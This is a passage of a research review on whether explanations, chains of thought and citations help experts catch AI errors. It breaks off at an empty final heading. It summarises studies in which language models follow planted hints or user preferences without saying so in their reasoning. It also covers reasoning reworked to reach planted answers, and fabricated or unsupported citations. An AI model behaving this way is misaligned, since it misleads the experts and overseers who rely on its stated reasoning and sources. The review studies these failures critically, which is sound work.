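Much of the early evidence in favor of explanations came from tasks at which the AI was far better than people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, which Bansal and colleagues discuss, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people given the AI's advice with explanations 74.6%. The AI's help raised people's scores, but they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

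Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each had a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, while others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

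One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME picked out as supporting the AI's answer, and some people also saw words supporting the opposite answer. For the LSAT questions, a researcher used a preparation book to write a sentence or two supporting the answer.

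On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's confidence score, and 88% accurate when they also saw the words supporting its answer. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks, but no explanation made them significantly more accurate than the confidence score did. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

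The book reviews were an exception, as people who saw an explanation did somewhat better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes easily and may have learned to discount it. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by a person made no significant difference. So better-written explanations may not solve the problem, since a well-written case for a wrong answer can also be convincing.

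### The cost of checking

Checking an explanation takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh this effort against the effort of doing the task themselves and the reward for getting it right. They tested the idea in five studies, in which 731 online workers solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

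In the first study, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People can solve a small maze almost at a glance, so a highlighted path saves them little work.

In the next test, people saw the path written out in words beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but following them took much longer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last study, people put a higher value on explanations that were easy to read, and on explanations for harder mazes.

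In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Software that can do this has already detected the error and could withhold the answer instead. But the result is evidence that people will reject a machine's wrong answer when the error is obvious, even without cognitive forcing (an interface step that makes people think for themselves).

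These mazes were unusually favorable to explanation because the path was always flawed when the answer was wrong, and only then. A SHAP chart offers no comparable check. Even if it is easy to read, it may contain nothing that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

### Why people's preferences are a poor guide

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking users whether they like them, or by testing whether users can predict the AI's decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, checked whether either method shows which explanations help people decide. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had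 recognized.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's decisions, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals as its explanation. In another, 102 people made the decisions themselves, and 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people in the second experiment answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists that most of them preferred, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

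Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task is misleading because it forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when making a real decision. Asking people to think aloud may also change what they do. When 11 people talked through their decisions in person, their preferences resembled those from the prediction task.

Explanations did raise overall accuracy on the real decisions, from 68% to 74%. However, people could have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

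### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

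Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same interface for both tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time on hotel reviews and on pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

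Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to defer to the AI. If so, that is encouraging for experts, but they may lose this advantage as models become better at the task than they are.

In their 2026 analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the explanations may not have helped anyone catch a mistake. If the AI is more accurate than the expert, an explanation that led her to accept all its answers would raise her score even if she corrected none of its errors. The comparison is also exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

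Another possibility is that explanations become useful only with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. When participants found out whether their answers were right, explanations were associated with human–AI pairs that outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. Without this feedback, explanations were associated with pairs that did worse than the better of the two.

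Feedback could plausibly teach people which explanations tend to accompany errors, but the evidence for this comes from comparing different experiments. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their human-AI pairs succeeded with or without explanations, so feedback may matter more than combining it with explanations. Feedback is also hard to get in many professions. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

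### Clinicians and wrong advice

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a simulation suite. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, either safe or unsafe, with four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses.

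The physicians' eyes settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. I would expect a larger increase if they had been using the explanations to work out what was wrong, although 19 people are too few to rule out such an increase.

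The physicians rated the explanations as useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but how useful they found each one was unrelated to how much they looked at it. They seemed to recognize some of the danger. Their final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, though their fluid doses showed no such difference.

Explanations may do more harm when the advice is wrong but not obviously dangerous. *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) discusses an experiment in which Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for five patient descriptions. The researchers deliberately made some of the recommendations wrong and varied the explanation, which could be a placebo that only mentioned diagnostic codes, general knowledge about the drugs, or a list of the patient's relevant features.

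When a wrong recommendation came with an explanation, clinicians chose less accurately than they did with no recommendation. Explanations based on the patient's features had the strongest effect. McCradden suggests that these explanations resemble a clinician's reasoning and so give the impression that the model has taken into account everything a clinician would. Feature-attribution methods such as SHAP produce this kind of explanation.

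In a 2026 experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and showed SHAP explanations to about half of the participants. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so consulting this AI made them slightly less accurate.

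People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with switching to wrong advice more often. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong advice less often, but this association was weaker.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause overreliance, but their evidence does not establish this. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so their decisions could have influenced the attitudes they reported. The researchers randomized only whether people saw explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and switching to wrong advice was 0.105, too small in a sample of 200 to distinguish from chance.

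### Explanation or validation?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that medicine should stop relying on explanations. They think current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people hope for in decisions about individual patients. They recommend that hospitals instead look for rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and that explainability not be a condition for using a model in the clinic.

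The experiments largely support them on feature attributions. If a doctor can't use a list of important features to tell right advice from wrong, requiring one will not protect patients, and the antidepressant study suggests it could put them at risk. The argument is much weaker against explanations that work like the highlighted path, such as a quotation from the patient's record that the doctor can look up.

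A hospital needs to test how doctors perform with a model as well as the model itself, because an accurate model can still mislead them. The test should separately count the cases in which the model is wrong. Explanations should have to pass the same test.

Some clinical evidence points the other way. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses and shows the factors behind each one. Junior clinicians set doses significantly more accurately with the system's help, though the improvement may have come from the recommended doses rather than the explanations. Both groups became more confident, which is a little worrying for the senior clinicians because their accuracy barely changed.

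He and colleagues had three medical experts review the explanations repeatedly, and engineers added constraints until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. This makes the explanations easier to follow and perhaps useful for teaching junior staff. But if the model ever sets a dose for a bad reason, an explanation constrained to look medically sensible is less likely to reveal it.

McCradden proposes a more modest role for the information that comes with a recommendation. The model in the antidepressant study estimated the risk that a patient would stop treatment, which is only one consideration in choosing a drug, along with side effects, cost and the patient's wishes. The clinicians who knew most about machine learning relied on the model less than their colleagues did, yet rated it more useful. McCradden suspects that they understood how narrow its task was. A clear statement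 of what a score measures doesn't verify the recommendation, but it shows the clinician which parts of the decision are left to her.

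## Can a language model's stated reasoning be used to check its answer?

A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, unlike a heat map or a feature score. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, it might write that the hypotenuse is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. Researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought. Writing one often makes models more accurate, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they answer.

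An expert could read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer, or as an argument to check on its merits. If the model had memorized the perimeter of this triangle and had not used the calculation it wrote, the record would be false, but a reader could still check the theorem and the sum and establish that 30 cm is right. A faithful record could also lead to a wrong answer, as it would if the model added the legs to get a hypotenuse of 17 and wrote exactly that.

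*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects real cases in which a model's stated reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. When other researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it combines a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with separate features for addition. When asked, the model described a different method. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and then use the right value later without comment, so a reader who followed the steps literally would not reach the same answer. Even so, Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

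### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers usually can't tell why a model chose an answer, but they can add something to the prompt that may sway the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work Barez and colleagues summarize, gave models a prompt with multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations argued for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

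In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints directly into the questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated their experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favored it, or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young kept the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, and a judge model read the reasoning in each. The measure is

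faithfulness rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Anthropic's researchers had found acknowledgement rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint also mattered a lot. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% of the professor's opinions and only 35.5% of the supposed earlier answers. This is a problem for experts, because they are likely to include their own opinions in their prompts.

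The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the grading was more lenient or the model had changed. Young also graded the same texts with a second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases and used judge models only for the unclear cases. For the professor hint, this procedure gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the original judge, probably because many texts mentioned the professor without attributing the answer to the professor's opinion.

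An expert who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see signs of the hint. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Calculations leave more traces than nudges

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes a single pass through the network. One pass allows only a limited amount of calculation, so the model has to write down intermediate results for any longer calculation. A hint that takes more than one pass to decode should therefore show up in the text.

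Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026). Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in data attached to the question. A complex hint gave a rule such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to option C.

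The experiment measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it chose that option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 for two of the open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always disclosed them. The experiment can't show whether the other models failed to decode the complex hints or were less likely to use them after working them out in writing.

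The evaluation organization METR had reached a similar result in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which distinguishes acknowledging a clue from showing the steps that used it. In one example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The text misstates where the numbers came from but shows the whole calculation. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written steps to decode the clue, and found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. However, METR had used an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues reliably, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

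A long calculation will probably be visible in the chain of thought, but a leading question or a patient's ethnicity can influence an answer without any calculation and may not be mentioned. If the chain of thought doesn't mention such an influence, a reader shouldn't take that as evidence that it had no effect.

### Preferences found in the user's files

An AI agent may pick up cues from emails, notes or browsing history rather than from the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue about the user's politics, or another preference, appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to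 infer the preference.

Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. On all 15 models, it did so less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The researchers also compared how often answers followed a preference silently. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this second gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

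Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given one transcript with tailoring and one without, it would identify the tailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points, with no detectable gain when the cue came through a tool. An analyst whose agent has read her notes could therefore get an assessment that leans towards her views, with reasoning that reads like an independent judgment.

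### Scoring an argument by what it does for the reader

An argument can be useful even if the model never used it. The relevant test is whether readers who see it get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call error verifiability. In their method, a reader judges an answer with no justification, and a reader then judges it with one. This sorts the answers into four groups:

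| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged incorrectly without it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | a | b |
| **AI is wrong** | c | d |

Each letter stands for the share of that group that readers judge correctly once they see the justification. The balanced score is the mean of the four:

v_bal = (a + b + c + d) / 4

Someone who accepts every answer gets a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, for a balanced score of 0.5. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this person's ordinary accuracy is 90%, although she has detected no errors. Her balanced score stays at 0.5 however often the AI is right. Someone who rejects every answer also scores 0.5.

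Zhu and colleagues tested people on 40 competition-level mathematics problems, ten from each group, so half of the answers were wrong. Nineteen undergraduates, working without scratch paper or a calculator, each judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications (about 127 of 152 judgments) and 80.9% of the time with them (about 123 of 152). The difference is much too small to show that justifications did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. The students were already good at judging answers without justifications, which left little room for improvement.

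### More accurate models, harder mistakes

For the rest of the study, three small AI models replaced the students as raters. Their agreement with the students was moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and Zhu and colleagues checked it only on mathematics. To match the students more closely, the researchers let the models reason before judging an answer alone, but made them judge immediately when it came with a justification. A justification may therefore persuade these models more easily than it would an expert who takes her time.

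With these raters, the more accurate models tended to get lower balanced scores. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama3.1-8B was right 77.9% of the time and had a balanced score of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 0.569. Almost all of the gap came from wrong answers. When raters accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 before seeing its justification, they corrected their verdict after seeing it only 7% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama3.1-8B. There were exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick, which was right on 90.3% of the competition problems and had the highest balanced score on them, 0.833.

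Zhu and colleagues think models are becoming more persuasive without their errors becoming easier to detect. But a very accurate model makes few mistakes, and those are probably the hardest to spot whatever it writes about them. Some answers counted as mistakes may also be correct. Young notes that about 6.7% of the official answers in MMLU, one of the question sets in both studies, are wrong. DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the official answers on 16.7% of the sampled MMLU questions, so a rater that accepted its justification may sometimes have been right.

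The evidence about preference training is better because it follows the same models through successive stages of training. Preference training adjusts a model towards the responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. Zhu and colleagues compared two small models before and after this stage on four sets of questions. In all eight comparisons, raters who had correctly rejected a wrong answer shown on its own were more likely to accept it after seeing the justification if the model had been through preference training. The overall balanced score fell only on the grade-school problems, because justifications for right answers generally became more convincing too.

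Dhoot and colleagues found something similar in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Before preference training, the model's reasoning often showed it giving in to a planted answer, in one case with the words "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After preference training, the model followed fewer hints, but it concealed 57% of those it followed, up from 43%. In the later transcripts, it tended to rework the problem until it reached the planted answer, which would be much harder for a reader to catch.

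### Rewriting helps only if it adds information

Tidier justifications did not reliably help, which suggests that poor presentation was not the problem. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler language. All three versions lowered the balanced score on the grade-school problems for every model they tried, and the effects elsewhere were small and mixed. The researchers also made answers sound uncertain when the model's confidence was lowest. This worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

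The rewrites that did help brought in information from outside the original justification. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and marked the steps where they disagreed, which raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08. This gave no consistent benefit on factual questions, where a stronger model had to check each claim. A small model then rewrote the justification and noted which claims were false or unverifiable, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

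These results fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it permits verification. A mathematical argument contains much of what a reader needs to test it, whereas a paragraph of history or medicine usually contains further claims that need checking. The notes also give the expert something new to rely on, since the model that checks the facts can be wrong. (Other researchers instead train models to write solutions that are easier to check from the start.)

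### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

A randomized experiment with radiologists seems to give a more favorable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

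| Format of advice | AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. But the AI alone outperformed all four groups of radiologists.

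Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, and it probably did compared with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists also gave it in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. With step-by-step reasoning, they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others.

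Compared with the single diagnosis, however, the reasoning brought no such benefit. Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis followed it in 25% or 31% of cases, again depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. Mistakes in the step-by-step reasoning also did not make radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. They adopted it 94% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 91% when it was correct. These figures suggest that radiologists were not using the steps to decide what to believe, though someone can notice a bad argument for a diagnosis and still accept it.

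The advice itself was also more accurate in the reasoning format, where GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 (five percentage points) than in the single-diagnosis format. The reasoning group kept its lead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. They also ran a separate comparison on only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. Radiologists scored 89.6% on these cases with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered, so it doesn't settle the question either.

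The results for the radiologists and for Zhu and colleagues' students conflict less than they seem to. Half of the answers the students saw were wrong, so a justification that only made them more willing to agree would have left their accuracy about the same. The AI that showed the radiologists its reasoning was right in 16 of 20 cases, so the same willingness to agree would have made the radiologists more accurate. Neither study found that people rejected wrong answers more often when they saw the reasoning than when they saw only the answer.

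Reasoning could still help a radiologist more than a student. If the text names a finding, such as a blocked vessel, she can look for it on the scan, which is evidence independent of the model's argument. To test whether radiologists do this, researchers could show them the same diagnoses, half of them wrong, with and without the reasoning.

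## How can an output carry evidence that an expert can check?

A radiologist can compare an AI's diagnosis with the scan, but much other AI work is text with no evidence attached, so developers have to supply something an expert can check. They can attach documents, a record of where each figure came from, tests or a formal proof. A lawyer must still read a cited case and judge what it supports, but a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician only has to decide whether it proves the right theorem.

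### Retrieval and citation

A language model with no access to documents writes its references from memory, and some of them do not exist. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents before it answers. In a typical system, software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds database passages with similar numbers and adds those passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites them. The search may return passages that resemble the question without answering it, and the model may misread a good passage or ignore it.

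Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations do their job:

citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (all statements about the outside world)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose an AI gives this five-sentence answer about an invented drug:

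| Sentence | What the citations support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers blood pressure. | A supports the sentence | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It can cause coughing and dizziness. | B supports coughing, C supports dizziness | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Patients take it once a day. | D supports the sentence, E is about another drug | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is safe in pregnancy. | F discusses its use in pregnancy but reaches no conclusion | No | 0 of 1 |
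| It is cheaper than its rivals. | No citation | No | None given |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The sentence about price may well be true, and the reader can at least see that it has no citation. The sentence about pregnancy is more dangerous because its link leads to a real page on the right subject, so a reader may assume the page supports it. Neither measure shows whether the sources are correct.

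Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four search engines in early 2023. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less precise citations, though four engines are too few to establish a rule. One likely reason is that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their sentences easy to support but often irrelevant.

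### Audits of legal citations

LexisNexis advertised its legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to it and to two rival tools from Thomson Reuters, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, then graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate, properly supported answer 65% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI did so only about 20% of the time, mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete.

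The links usually led to real documents, so the advertisement was true in a narrow sense. But Westlaw's tool cited one Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held, and in another case presented a defendant's announcement as the court's position. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited the decision that had struck it down. A lawyer who only confirmed that these cases existed would have missed all three errors.

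Magesh and colleagues tested the tools between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the products have changed since. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Westlaw product. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so each describes particular tools at one point in time.

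In the more recent *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. Early models invented about 25% of their citations or attached the wrong name to a real one. This rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are minimum error rates because they leave out real cases that don't support the claim. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so each draft takes longer to check.

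*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 legal matters in which AI hallucinations came up, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. Wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by judges probably explain some of the increase.

### Medicine and web research

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a tool that splits each medical answer into separate statements and uses a language model to compare each one with the answer's sources. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that an earlier version agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The 2025 audit covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something their sources did not fully support.

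GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These failures seem to cluster in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement therefore has a reason to check the rest of that answer more carefully.

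Invented references are the easier problem to fix. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could find all 47 publications cited by OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 citations. Most of the others were vague mentions of guidelines. The comparison didn't test whether the publications supported the advice. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* didn't test for support either. It found that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopedic guidelines matched the official record in every detail. That figure would be an upper limit on the share usable as evidence, except that the study also counted small typing errors as failures.

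Research agents that search the web also find relevant pages more reliably than they report what those pages say. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but an AI judge found that the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

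The method may exaggerate the failures. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover, and it counted uncertain cases as unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes another benchmark, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Because results differ this much between methods, any single percentage is a poor guide to how much checking a report needs.

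### The right case and the wrong page

A source can discuss the exact subject of a claim without supporting it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models can detect this. Verma took real legal citations and replaced either the whole case or only the page number. With only the page number changed, a citation for a rule about notice might lead to a page about remedies in the same case. Each model received the text of the cited page and had to decide whether it supported the claim.

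Across 14 configurations, models caught 93% to 100% of the swapped cases but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. They tended to accept a page because it was on the same topic. The artificial errors may differ from those AI systems make when drafting, but the experiment isolates the judgment a reviewer needs to make.

A model that catches more errors can also waste more of the reviewer's time with false alarms. GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions but also flagged 34.9% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong page numbers and flagged 4.1% of the correct citations. In a document with 48 correct citations and two wrong page numbers, GPT-4o would on average catch 1.2 of the errors and raise about 17 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 0.7 and raise about two.

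A search tool helps a checker catch some errors more than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted five types of error into extracts from legal briefs and let GPT-5 search for the cited cases. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It missed some errors because page numbers were hard to obtain outside commercial databases. That difficulty also puts people without a lawyer at a disadvantage.

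A verbatim quotation makes the comparison easier because software can confirm that the words appear in the source, and the reader can compare the claim with the quotation instead of searching a long document. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies this approach to clinical guidelines. Its AI judge must treat the quotation as the only evidence and mark a claim as contradicted if the quotation conflicts with any part of it. The reader still needs the surrounding text, since a quotation can leave out a qualification, such as a sentence that limits a treatment to adults.

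### Support is not the whole case

An answer can have perfect citation scores and still be misleading. Suppose a legal memo cites three decisions accurately but omits a fourth, from a higher court, that overruled them. Its citation precision and recall could both be 100%. Similarly, a medical summary might correctly report two small trials in which a drug worked but omit a larger one in which it didn't.

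*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for the relevant court, date and stage of the case. Evaluators should also consider authorities that the answer left out. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar point about health advice, where a source may exist and support the claim but still be inadequate for the patient.

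Omissions are easiest to find when the source material has clear limits. A lawyer can compare a summary of a witness's testimony with the transcript, and *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an attempt to flag both missing and unsupported facts for the reviewer. The medical literature has no such limits, so a doctor who suspects that an AI missed a trial has to run her own search, and even a careful search can't prove that nothing else exists.

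An answer can also cite accurate sources but exaggerate their findings. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a cancer guideline, and both often described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". An oncologist can correct that if she reads the trial and knows how large an effect would change practice, which is knowledge that a link alone doesn't provide.

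### What readers do with sources

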